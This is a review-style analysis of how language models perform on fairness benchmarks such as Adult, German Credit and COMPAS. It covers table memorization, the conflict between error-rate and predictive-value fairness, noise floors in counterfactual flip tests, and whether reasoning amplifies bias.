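Adult, German Credit and PISA have between 14 and 29 features, so a handful of solved examples is unlikely to teach a model much about how these features combine. But real prompts also name the features, which makes a large difference. Bordt and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ACS Income, a newer dataset that resembles Adult. With 20 examples and ordinary feature names, both models were right 77% or 78% of the time. When they replaced the names with labels such as X1 and X2 and put the numbers on a standard scale, accuracy fell to 59% and 57%.

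The models therefore seem to predict mostly from what they already associate with words like "occupation" and "married". This fits the finding that GPT-3.5 kept doing better than guessing on Adult even when Liu and colleagues flipped the labels in its examples. It also means that stereotypes can easily affect the predictions. An agent that can run code could avoid this by training an ordinary classifier, but the fairness of its predictions would then be the classifier's.

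### Have the models already seen the tables?

Most of these datasets have been online for years with their labels. A model that has memorized the labels will look more accurate than it would on new applicants, and the gaps between groups in its predictions will move closer to the gaps in the labels.

Garnelo and Czarnecki tested this by removing every row of one class from the training data and then asking for predictions on those rows. A method that learns only from the prompt can't predict a class it has never seen, so it must score zero, as all eight ordinary methods did. Opus recovered the missing labels almost perfectly on the well-known iris and breast cancer datasets, and recovered most of them on two others.

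The evidence for the fairness datasets is weaker. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can recite the first rows of Adult but not later ones. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues used a more sensitive test in *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025). They masked a fifth of the values in a row and gave the model five options for filling them in, or showed it five complete rows and asked which was real. By their criterion, all six models they list had prior knowledge of Adult, and five had prior knowledge of the Taiwan credit data.

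Silvestri and colleagues' criterion is only that the model beats random guessing, and a model could do that on Adult without having seen the file, for example by knowing that husbands are usually men. They accept that this is the weakest grade of evidence, and they did not measure how much prior exposure raises a model's accuracy. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) offers a similar hint for medical data. It reports that GPT-4o could name the features of a public heart dataset and produce realistic rows, which shows familiarity with the table's layout more than with particular patients.

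Bordt and colleagues measured how memorization affects accuracy by changing digits that should not matter, then rewording the feature names and rounding the numbers. These changes lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 6 points across five memorized datasets, but had no such effect on datasets released after training. On Adult, though, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 81% to 79%, and logistic regression scored 86% on the original data.

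Memorization therefore doesn't explain why the language models are less accurate than ordinary classifiers in these comparisons, since if anything it raises their accuracy. Its effect on fairness is unknown, because none of these studies measured gaps between groups before and after the changes. Results from fine-tuned models need particular care. Gorla and Puduppully found that Tabula-8B's training tables contained test rows from a dataset on women's employment, one of the datasets on which it performed best.

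### Faults in German Credit and Adult

**German Credit** has a more basic problem: it doesn't reliably identify which customers are women. Single men share a code with women who are or have been married, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's page for *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the dataset. The original labels call everyone with this code female. Any comparison of "men" and "women" in German Credit therefore mixes the sexes, including those by Li and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Cherepanova and colleagues.

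The page describes severe errors in the explanations of the codes generally. These errors could hurt language models more than ordinary classifiers. An ordinary classifier learns what a code predicts regardless of its label, but a language model uses the label's meaning, so a wrong label gives it wrong information about the customer. Nobody seems to have tested how much of GPT-3.5's poor performance on this dataset comes from the wrong labels. Some credit researchers have already switched to the corrected data. *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* uses it and cites a 2019 report by Grömping on the errors. The correction does not restore the missing information about sex.

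The records also date from 1973 to 1975, and their compilers deliberately oversampled bad loans, so the 30% share of bad risks is far higher than the bank's true share. As with the balanced samples of Adult, a parity gap measured on these records would differ from the gap in the bank's actual population.

**Adult** records only whether a person's income is above or below $50,000, and few women in the data earn more than that. The true positive rate for women is therefore calculated from a small group, which is one reason equal opportunity gaps on Adult vary so much. The threshold also determines the parity gap that a perfect model would have. If the threshold were low enough for nearly everyone to pass, that gap would shrink towards zero even though incomes stayed the same.

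## Predicting reoffending: which measure of fairness should count?

In 2016 ProPublica, a US news organization, and Northpointe, the company that sold the COMPAS software, reached opposite conclusions about racial bias in scores for the same Florida defendants. They disagreed because they used different measures of fairness. Language models tested on these defendants raise the same problem, and most studies report only some of the measures needed to judge the models.

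### The 2016 dispute

The COMPAS software labels scores up to 4 out of 10 as "low". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treated any higher score as a prediction of reoffending and checked it against new arrests over two years. The percentages below are calculated from its published counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
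| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged as higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasized the false positive rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, the software had flagged Black people nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe emphasized the positive predictive value, shown in the last row. A judge could take a flag to mean about the same chance of a new arrest for either group, roughly 60%. ProPublica didn't dispute in its reply that the predictive values were similar, but argued that the results look very different to defendants whom the software wrongly classed as future criminals.

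Some critics also thought ProPublica had set the threshold for flagging defendants too low. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that large gaps in error rates remained at higher thresholds, and showed why.

### Why the two demands conflict

Let $p$ be a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate, FPR its false positive rate and PPV its positive predictive value. These four numbers always satisfy

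$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

The formula can be derived just by counting people. In a group of 100, the model correctly flags $100 \times p \times \text{TPR}$ reoffenders. Multiplying this by $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ gives the number of people it flags wrongly, and dividing that number by the $100 \times (1-p)$ people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

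Suppose that the true positive rate and the predictive value are both 0.6 in two groups with different base rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend, out of 100 | 50 | 40 |
| Reoffend and flagged (60% of those) | 30 | 24 |
| All flagged (so that 60% of flags are right) | 50 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged | 20 | 16 |
| Do not reoffend | 50 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.27 |

No change to the model's design can close this gap while the other two numbers stay equal. Equalizing the error rates instead would make flags less accurate for one group than for the other. If both groups had a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.3, a flag would be right 67% of the time in group A and 57% in group B.

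The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model's flags are never wrong. Chouldechova also cites a proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that a similar conflict arises for scores as well as yes-or-no flags. A score is calibrated if people with the same score reoffend equally often, whatever their group. Except in similar special cases, a calibrated score cannot also give both groups the same average score among reoffenders and the same average among non-reoffenders.

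For COMPAS, lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, with equal predictive values, would have meant missing about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. Different base rates explain about 15 of the 21 percentage points between the two groups' false positive rates. If Black defendants had had the same true positive rate and predictive value as white defendants, the formula gives them a false positive rate of 38%, not 45%. The rest of the gap arose because the software flagged Black reoffenders more readily than white ones.

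### What the decision is for

Which gap matters most depends on what happens to people after the flag. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty $t_{\max}$ and everyone else the minimum $t_{\min}$. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants is then

$$(t_{\max} - t_{\min}) \times (\text{FPR}_{\text{Black}} - \text{FPR}_{\text{white}})$$

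If defendants flagged as high risk received a twelve-month penalty and the others received none, ProPublica's false positive rates would mean that Black defendants who were not arrested again received 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who were not arrested again. Longer criminal records explain only part of the gap in false positive rates. Among people who were not arrested again, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the degree of the charge.

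This is a strong argument for prioritizing the gap in false positive rates when a flag leads to detention or a longer sentence. It is weaker when a flag brings extra support, because a reoffender who isn't flagged misses out on that support. Predictive value still matters in both cases, because a judge who knows that flags are less often correct for one group has a reason to treat that group's flags differently.

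The statistical parity gap, which nearly every study of language models reports, is the hardest measure to defend for predicting reoffending. Chouldechova sets it aside as hard to justify in this setting. Equal flag rates make sense for admissions or hiring, where an institution may want to accept similar shares of each group, but few people would want a court to detain equal shares regardless of risk.

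### Race gaps with language models

The next table compares three studies, with the COMPAS software's gaps for reference. All gaps are in percentage points. The false positive gap is always measured among people with no new arrest, whichever outcome the study codes as positive.

| Study | Model | Parity gap | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProPublica's counts | COMPAS software | 24.0 | 21.4 |
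| Li and colleagues | GPT-3.5, four examples | 31.5 | 26.6 |
| | Logistic regression | 22.3 | 20.6 |
| | Neural network | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-3.5, no examples | 42.3 | 33.4 |
| | Random forest | 27.1 | 19.9 |
| | Neural network | 28.0 | 20.1 |
| *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* | GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 60.8 | 77.8 |
| | Average of four ordinary classifiers | 28.7 | 23.6 |

In each study, the language model had wider gaps than the ordinary classifiers and the COMPAS software itself, but was hardly more accurate. Every model in the table made correct predictions for 63% to 67% of the defendants.

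GPT-4o-mini's false positive gap of 78 points is extreme. It means that the model wrongly predicted reoffending for at least 78% of the people in one group who did not reoffend, and for at most 22% of such people in the other. The parity gap was still 43 points after fine-tuning on the full training data, but fell to 12 points after fine-tuning on data that the researchers had adjusted to weaken the link between race and the outcome.

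The studies differ in how they group defendants by race, which features they include and how they word the prompt, so the rising figures don't show that models are becoming less fair. Solved examples alone make a large difference. When Liu and colleagues added fifty to the prompt, GPT-3.5's parity gap fell from 42 points to 25, slightly below the gaps of both their classifiers.

None of the three studies reports predictive values by race, so none directly answers Northpointe's question, but the published figures for GPT-3.5 allow a rough calculation. In Liu and colleagues' test without examples, the model flagged about 60% of African-American defendants and 18% of the others, and roughly 65% of the flagged people in both groups reoffended. But it also flagged 44% of the African-American defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 11% of the other defendants who did not. Li and colleagues'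 figures, combined with the base rates in ProPublica's data, imply predictive values of about 64% for Black defendants and 61% for white defendants, and false positive rates of about 47% and 20%.

GPT-3.5's predictions therefore raise the same dispute as the software's did in 2016. They would pass the vendor's test and fail ProPublica's by a wider margin than the software did. A study that reported only predictive values could have called them fair. If a study reports any three of the four quantities for each group, readers can work out the fourth, but they can't do so from the absolute gaps between groups alone.

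### The disputed score inside the prompt

Both studies of GPT-3.5 included the COMPAS software's own risk assessment in the prompt, so the model may have partly repeated the gaps that ProPublica criticized. But repetition cannot explain the whole parity gap of 31.5 points that Li and colleagues found. Chouldechova found that 24.5% of the score distributions of Black and white defendants does not overlap, so no rule that uses only the score can have a parity gap above 24.5 points. Li and colleagues' test set had about 1,600 people, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

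The extra gap could come from race or from features such as age and prior charges. In Li and colleagues' test, switching the recorded race changed about 5% of GPT-3.5's decisions, so direct use of race can account for at most about 6 of the 31.5 points. Most of the gap must have come from the score and the other features.

Without examples, GPT-3.5 relied on race much more. When Liu and colleagues deleted race from the records, the parity gap fell from 42 points to 24 and the false positive gap from 33 to 16. The remaining parity gap is about as large as copying the score would produce, but that could be a coincidence. Neither study removed both race and the score to see how much of the gap would remain.

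### Arrests and offences

All these error rates depend on records of new arrests. ProPublica left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date, which makes the outcome closer to new crime, but the records still omit crimes by people the police did not catch. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015. Some defendants recorded as not reoffending probably did reoffend.

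This would matter less for comparisons between groups if the police caught reoffenders at the same rate in each. Suppose instead that 60% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in the first group and 65% in the second. The recorded base rates would be 48% and 39%. A perfect model would flag 60% of each group. Measured against the arrest records, its false positive rate would be 23% in the first group and 34% in the second, so it would seem biased against the group whose reoffenders the police catch less often.

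Researchers can use arrest data to measure how well a model predicts arrests and whether its errors fall more heavily on one group. The two fairness demands conflict because base rates differ between groups, and arrest data cannot show how much of that difference reflects crime and how much reflects policing. Better prompts or larger models do not help, because the table does not contain the information needed.

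ProPublica also made a mistake in compiling the file. It kept some reoffenders whom it had followed for less than two years, but dropped other people followed for equally short periods. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, but it changes the predictive values. With the software's overall error rates unchanged, the formula gives a predictive value of about 52% at the corrected base rate, compared with the 61% ProPublica reported for all defendants. ProPublica's main argument is therefore unaffected, but both groups' flags were less reliable than either side believed. Studies of language models that use ProPublica's file contain the same error.

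### Who supplied the risk assessment

More recently, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, examined whether models' decisions depend on details that should not matter. They wrote 3,000 short cases in ten fields, each in two versions, and tested 11 models on samples of them. The two versions differed in a person's name or demographic group ("James Smith" or "Jamal Washington"), the prestige of a source, or whether the wording was positive or negative. In criminal justice, the average flip rates were 3.7% for names and groups, 2.8% for prestige and 1.8% for positive or negative wording. All were below the noise floor of about 5%, which they estimated from pairs with only trivial differences in wording.

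Invented cases may be too easy, so they also built 300 cases from the charges, ages and prior offences in COMPAS and gave them to GPT-5.2:

| What changed | Pairs | Flip rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name or race | 200 | 7.5% | 4.6–12.0% |
| Source of the risk assessment | 50 | 14.0% | 7.0–26.2% |
| Wording about reoffending or rehabilitation | 50 | 16.0% | 8.3–28.5% |

The result for race is too uncertain to distinguish from the noise floor. The other two results are clearly above it, although they are based on only seven and eight changed decisions.

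Basu and Chakraborty conclude that their invented cases probably understate real bias. They compare GPT-5.2's results on the COMPAS cases with the average of all 11 models on the invented ones, which they acknowledge is a weakness. GPT-5.2's flip rates on the invented cases, across all ten fields, were 2%, 6% and 3%, so averaging in steadier models does not fully explain the increase. The increase could still reflect the difference between criminal cases and the other fields.

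The 14% figure is relevant to the earlier studies because Li and colleagues' prompt names the COMPAS software as the source of the score. If GPT-3.5 was similarly sensitive, part of its result may depend on that label. A changed decision is not always a fault, since a judge might also have good reasons to trust one risk assessment more than another.

As a remedy, Basu and Chakraborty propose having the model extract a few facts from the case and letting a fixed set of rules decide. This lowered the overall flip rate for seven of nine models but raised GPT-5.2's from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because that model extracted the facts inconsistently. For defendants, someone would also have to write the rules, and the same conflict between error rates and predictive value would arise.

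### Reversing inconsistent answers

*Improving Fairness in LLMs Through Testing-Time Adversaries* (Gregio, Pons and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to correct the decisions without retraining the model. The method creates eight versions of each defendant's record, covering every combination of two sexes, two races and two degrees of charge (misdemeanour or felony). If fewer than 90% of the versions get the same answer as the original, the method reverses the original answer, so a single disagreement is enough.

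They tested this on Llama 3 8B with eight prompts, each containing four solved examples. The COMPAS score was again among the features. These are the average gaps between Black and white defendants over the eight prompts, in percentage points:

| Gap | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 25 | 9 |
| True positive rate | 23 | 9 |
| False positive rate | 20 | 6 |
| Positive predictive value | 10 | 17 |

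Accuracy stayed at about 66%, so the smaller gaps did not come from a collapse in performance. But the gap in predictive value widened with each of the eight prompts, as one would expect from Chouldechova's formula. When the error rates of two groups with different base rates move closer together, their predictive values tend to move apart. Gregio and colleagues present the method as a clear gain in fairness, but it made the model fairer only by ProPublica's standard and less fair by Northpointe's.

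The method also does not improve individual fairness. Suppose the model predicts reoffending for a Black man but not for a white man with the same record. Both men have the same eight versions, and the model's answers to these differ, so the method reverses both answers and predicts reoffending only for the white man. The flip rate for race does not change, but the bias in each changed pair is reversed. The group gaps shrink because this reversed bias offsets differences that come from the score and the other features.

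Including the degree of the charge makes the reversals even harder to justify. A felony charge is not a sensitive attribute, and a court may have good reason to consider it. Yet if a model's answer depends only on whether the charge is a felony, and not on race or sex, the method treats that as a sign of bias and reverses the decision.

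## Does a changed decision show bias or instability?

Gregio and colleagues propose reversing a decision if it changes with the recorded sex or race, which makes sense only if the change is a sign of bias. Many auditors assume it is. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, tested 18 language models that grade call-centre workers from transcripts of their calls. Changing details such as a worker's name, job title or politeness reversed between 5.4% and 13.0% of the yes-or-no judgments, depending on the model. The researchers take a higher rate to mean that the model's judgments depend more on the changed detail.

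A language model can change its answer even when nothing relevant has changed. If 8% of its decisions would have changed anyway, a flip rate of 9% is weak evidence of bias. Li and colleagues base their case for the individual fairness of GPT-3.5 on flip rates, so the strength of that case depends on how much of each flip rate is noise.

### Measuring the noise floor

The simplest way to measure the noise floor is to send the same prompt several times. *Instability Floors* did this with a medical agent that takes a patient from triage to prescription. It ran the agent on Claude Haiku 4.5 ten times for each of 16 invented cases and compared six yes-or-no actions between every pair of runs. The action differed in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria. Five other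 models had overall floors between 2.5% and 23.7%, with no clear relationship to their size.

The study also derives how the floor and a real effect combine. Suppose a model approves an applicant with probability $p_m$ when the record says "male" and $p_f$ when it says "female". The chance that one run of each version gives different decisions is

$$p_m(1-p_f)+p_f(1-p_m)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[2p_m(1-p_m)+2p_f(1-p_f)\right]+(p_m-p_f)^2$$

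The first term is the average of the two noise floors, each of which is the chance that two runs of the same version disagree. The effect of sex adds only its square to this average. If the model approves an applicant 50% of the time as a man and 60% of the time as a woman, the noise floors are 50% and 48%, which average 49%, and the flip rate is 50%. A 10-point difference in the chance of a loan raises the flip rate by just 1 point, so a flip rate close to the noise floor is not evidence of fairness.

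The direction of the flips is much more informative. Among 1,000 such applicants, about 300 would get the loan only as women and 200 only as men. If sex had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 100,000. This comparison, called McNemar's test, needs just one run per version. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), which studies language models that judge whether a text is biased, also tests the direction of changed judgments against an even split.

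An even split does not rule out an effect. A model might favour women among young applicants and men among older ones, and the two effects could cancel out. Detecting these effects requires running both versions of each record many times.

Many studies set the temperature to 0 so that the model always picks its most likely answer. In *Instability Floors*, this removed all disagreement between runs for three of four models on a local computer and most of it for the fourth. Runs of a model on a commercial server still disagreed in 2.3% of comparisons. A server can add numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is handling, and rounding makes the result depend slightly on that order. A test at temperature 0 also doesn't show how a model behaves at other settings. If changing an applicant's sex moves the chance of approval under ordinary sampling from 49% to 51%, that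 chance has barely changed, but the decision at temperature 0 flips.

The floor has to fit the model and the task. Basu and Chakraborty used one floor of about 5% for all 11 of their models. Changing names and demographic groups flipped 2.2% of decisions on average, and less than 5% in each of the ten fields. They conclude that safeguards against demographic bias mostly work. But a real effect can only raise the expected flip rate above the floor, so a result well below 5% suggests that the floor is too high for these cases. Claude Opus 4.6 changed only 1.3% of its decisions across all the tests, including those on prestige and wording, so a 5% floor could hide a real bias in that model.

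### Comparing with harmless rewording

Repeating a prompt does not capture all the noise. Replacing "man" with "woman" also changes the wording, and language models can react to changes of wording that carry no meaning. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that researchers can't attribute a flip to sex until they know how often an equally small, harmless edit causes one. The harmless edit plays the role of a placebo in a drug trial. Their method has three steps:

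1. Count how many tokens (words or parts of words) change when the person's sex changes.
2. Have another language model reword the original prompt without altering its meaning, changing about the same share of tokens.
3. Run all the versions and test whether changing the sex affects the answers more than the rewording does.

Larger edits flipped more answers in a set of medical cases. Rewording that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers about whether the patient could manage at home, and rewording that changed 60% flipped 14%.

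Yang and colleagues first applied the idea to 919 clinical vignettes from medical exam questions, after removing those in which sex was relevant to the diagnosis. With a DeepSeek-R1 model of 8 billion parameters, changing the patient's sex altered 14.9% of the answers and rewording one sentence altered 14.1%, a difference well within chance. With a 70-billion-parameter version, the same changes altered 7.4% and 6.0% of the answers. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 4% of the time, so the larger model probably did respond to the patient's sex, but general sensitivity to wording could account for most of its changed answers.

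They then reanalysed a medical dataset on which earlier researchers had reported that models were sensitive to patients' sex and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect than rewording, and none of the five involved sex. Rewording was also a stricter standard than rerunning. Across 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit's effect exceeded the noise from repeated runs in 14, but only 2 of those also exceeded the effect of rewording. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain part of the drop.

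Another of their experiments repeated an audit of pain treatment with GPT-2 Large, a small and very old model. Five of the 28 comparisons between groups defined by race and sex showed a significant difference in the probability of refusing treatment. In four of those five, harmless rewording also changed the probability significantly. This casts some doubt on the original finding, but the group and rewording effects can both be significant and still differ in size or direction. Three of the five differences put Asian men at a disadvantage, and counting how often rewording also had a significant effect does not explain that pattern.

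The same difficulty affects their most striking null result. On 70 written decision scenarios, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a "yes" from Llama 3.1 70B by 1.0 on average, enough to move a probability from 50% to 73%. Yet none of 14 changes to race, sex or age had a significantly larger effect than rewording. These tests compared the size of the shifts, not their direction. Suppose rewording raises the log-odds by 1 in half of the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the other half, while changing the race raises them by 1 in every scenario. The shifts are equally large on average, but only the change of race consistently favours one group. Yang and colleagues did not run a directional test because they considered it less suitable for these scenarios.

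Where the direction of changes was tested, the results showed a bias that counting flips had almost missed. Qwen3-32B read 4,472 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's sex flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than rewording did, but the model's scores shifted consistently towards "nurse" for women. The probability of a shift this consistent occurring by chance is far below one in a billion. The shift was small, at about half a point on a scale where scores typically varied by 15 to 20 points between biographies.

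Rewording a prompt can accidentally change its meaning. Some answers then change for good reason, which makes the baseline too high and a real effect of sex harder to detect. This is less of a problem for tables, where changing "Male" to "Female" alters one word and the baseline could alter one other word that should not matter.

Li and colleagues made no such comparison, so their flip rates for GPT-3.5 include an unknown amount of noise. Logistic regression always computes the same answer from the same numbers, so its noise floor is zero, and its 21% flip rate on PISA came entirely from the weight it gave to sex. Sex may have affected GPT-3.5's decisions on PISA even less than its 5.8% flip rate suggests. On German Credit, noise could account for all of GPT-3.5's flips, so they don't show that it discriminated more than the classifiers did.

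### When the test itself changes the answer

How a test presents people can also affect the result. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The main experiments used job applications, credit files and emergency patients, with names that suggested different races and sexes. The models rated each person from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four people side by side.

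An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them in rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal. None of their 36 planned group comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. For hiring, they could also rule out a ranking penalty of more than 0.052 positions for Black names. Their ranking results for borrowers and patients were too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the one the earlier study reported.

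The order of the candidates had a larger estimated effect than any name. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. But the difference could be due to chance, so the data do not support the paper's claim that verdicts reflect how the audit was constructed more than demographic bias. The data do show that if a test always lists one group first, the effect of order could look like bias in favor of that group.

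Obvious tests are also hard to interpret. When the four applications were identical apart from names that suggested different races, the models always ranked them equal. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and described those as bias tests just as often. The ties may therefore mean that the applications were equally good, rather than that the models were hiding a preference.

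This is less of a concern for the flip tests in this field, which show the model only one version of a person at a time. When asked the same open question about single applications, the models almost never mentioned a fairness test. They reported one much more often when the question was multiple-choice, but they also labeled 74% of sets with no racial contrast as fairness tests, so the answer options probably prompted the label.

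Errors in even a careful audit can look like bias. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks, new wording appeared to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points relative to white applicants. This happened because a scheduling error had paired Black names with weaker applications. The effect disappeared when they compared the same applications.

### Does reasoning make decisions less fair?

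Pan and colleagues tested whether language models make fairer decisions when they write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. They used three models with 32 billion parameters each: QwQ, Qwen3 and R1-Distill, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to reason. They took 5,000 records each from Adult, COMPAS and the Taiwan credit data, and paired each record with a copy that differed only in sex or, for COMPAS, race. They ran each model on both versions twice at temperature 0, once with reasoning and once with an empty reasoning section in the prompt, which made it answer immediately.

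In the 41,404 pairs with usable answers, reasoning removed 620 flips and created 3,508. Another 68 pairs flipped both with and without reasoning. The overall flip rate rose from 1.7% to 8.6%. The last column of the table shows how many of the new flips gave the worse prediction (low income, reoffending or default) to the female or non-white version.

| Model and dataset | Flip rate, immediate answer | Flip rate, after reasoning | Flips removed | Flips created | Created flips against women or non-white people |
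|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, Adult | 2.1% | 7.9% | 75 | 362 | 186 (51%) |
| Qwen3, COMPAS | 2.9% | 6.9% | 143 | 344 | 174 (51%) |
| Qwen3, Taiwan credit | 0.5% | 2.1% | 23 | 105 | 44 (42%) |
| QwQ, Adult | 3.2% | 9.0% | 152 | 443 | 231 (52%) |
| QwQ, COMPAS | 0.3% | 7.0% | 15 | 351 | 269 (77%) |
| QwQ, Taiwan credit | 2.5% | 12.0% | 121 | 595 | 363 (61%) |
| R1-Distill, Adult | 2.0% | 13.3% | 77 | 646 | 337 (52%) |
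| R1-Distill, COMPAS | 0.3% | 12.5% | 4 | 179 | 116 (65%) |
| R1-Distill, Taiwan credit | 0.2% | 9.7% | 10 | 483 | 207 (43%) |

Smaller tests with Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 gave a similar result, with 614 flips created and 82 removed.

Pan and colleagues traced how the flips arise by cutting each chain of reasoning into ten equal parts. After each part, they made the model answer immediately, recorded its probability of "yes", and compared the probabilities for the two versions of the person. In pairs where reasoning created a flip, the average gap grew from 2 percentage points to 84. Typically, one version kept its original answer while the other drifted to the opposite one. In pairs where reasoning removed a flip, the average gap shrank from 14 points to 2.

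Pan and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies bias whenever the evidence it accumulates is biased. In one of their examples, the reasoning does contain stereotyped remarks about gender. But the growing gap is not independent evidence of bias, because they selected pairs whose answers agreed at the start and differed at the end, so the gap had to grow. The high confidence of the final answers doesn't establish bias either, because they report that reasoning generally made the models more confident, whether or not the pair ended in a flip.

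#### How many new flips would occur without bias?

Almost all the pairs agreed before reasoning, which left far more room to create flips than to remove them. Pan and colleagues' own formula shows the effect. Let $p$ be the chance that reasoning changes a "no" to a "yes", and $q$ the chance that it changes a "yes" to a "no". Assume that these chances are the same for both versions of a person and that the versions change independently. Then

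$$\text{expected flips created}=2p(1-p)\,N_{\text{both no}}+2q(1-q)\,N_{\text{both yes}}$$

$$\text{expected flips removed}=\left[p(1-q)+q(1-p)\right]N_{\text{different}}$$

where each $N$ is the number of pairs that start in that state. With QwQ on COMPAS, 4,981 of the 5,000 pairs began with two "no" answers, and reasoning changed about half of all "no" answers to "yes". The formula predicts 2,487 created flips and 8 removed, although it assumes no difference between the races. The actual numbers were about 350 and 15. Fewer flips appeared than the formula predicts because the two versions share nearly all their text and tend to change together. In all nine settings, the formula predicts more created flips than removed ones.

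Overall, 10% of the pairs whose decisions differed before reasoning still differed afterwards, and 9% of the pairs that had agreed now differed. Whether a pair differed before reasoning therefore did little to predict whether it would differ afterwards. Qwen3 on Adult was an exception, with rates of 30% and 7%.

Pan and colleagues argue that sampling noise can't explain the extra flips, because at temperature 0 the same prompt should always produce the same reasoning. This rules out most of the noise from repeated runs, but not sensitivity to wording. A single different word near the start could change one sentence of the reasoning, then the next, until the final answers differ. Altering a detail that should not matter and counting the flips that reasoning creates would test for this, but the paper includes no such control in its main experiments or its nine appendices. Without one, the rise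 from 1.7% to 8.6% shows that reasoning makes decisions more sensitive to small edits, but not that it makes the models more biased.

#### Where the flips lean one way

The direction of the flips is better evidence. On Adult, the created flips split almost evenly for all three models, as do Qwen3's on COMPAS. With QwQ on COMPAS, however, 269 of the 351 created flips predicted reoffending only for the non-white version, far more than chance could produce. R1-Distill's flips leaned the same way on the minority of COMPAS pairs for which it gave usable answers. On the Taiwan credit data, the flips that reasoning created mostly disfavored women with QwQ and men with R1-Distill, and both imbalances are also too large to attribute to chance.

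The paper's pooled count of 1,638 to 1,870 obscures this pattern because it records which version got the "yes", and a "yes" is favorable on Adult but unfavorable on the other two datasets. If we instead count which version got the worse prediction, 1,927 of the new flips went against the female or non-white version and 1,581 went the other way. QwQ on COMPAS accounts for more than half of that difference.

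Pan and colleagues' group gaps changed by at most 3.5 points. Their published counts show that every person appears once in each group, so the gaps measure only the effect of the label. The usual parity gaps between real groups also reflect differences in criminal history or income. Reasoning raised QwQ's gap in predicted reoffending on COMPAS from 0.3 to 3.7 points, which is considerable for the effect of a label alone. The label in the prompt was "Non-White", an unusual way to describe a defendant, and the effect might be different with "Black" or "Hispanic".

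Pan and colleagues cite one earlier study in which reasoning models showed less stereotyping and another in which reasoning increased it. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran their hiring ratings for two models with reasoning switched on, the small advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. The evidence so far does not support a general rule that reasoning makes decisions more or less discriminatory, so a model tested without reasoning needs a new test before anyone uses it with reasoning.

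### Arbitrary decisions can still be unfair

Suppose a bank's model refuses a woman a loan because her record says "female", but changing "40 hours a week" to "41" would also have reversed the decision, and just as many men lose loans in the same way. The model may not discriminate against women, but it has still refused her a loan that an equally qualified applicant would get. She has grounds for complaint under the principle that similar people should be treated similarly. On this view, Pan and colleagues are right to count every flip as a failure of individual fairness, even if many of the flips are unrelated to sex or race.

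There is a similar debate in research on ordinary classifiers, where several models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) compares this to a coin toss the developer makes while designing the system. It observes that law and medicine typically involve a single high-stakes decision with no equivalent alternative, so a defendant can't try another court. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, cites arguments that decisions that vary between equally accurate models are hard to justify and that individuals bear the consequences. It also notes that research has rarely tested whether these differences persist when a human makes the final decision.

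*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) compares models that predict reoffending with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates, and measures how consistent their predictions are for each person. By this measure, even a logistic regression with a flip rate of zero can be arbitrary if an equally good model would have produced a different decision.

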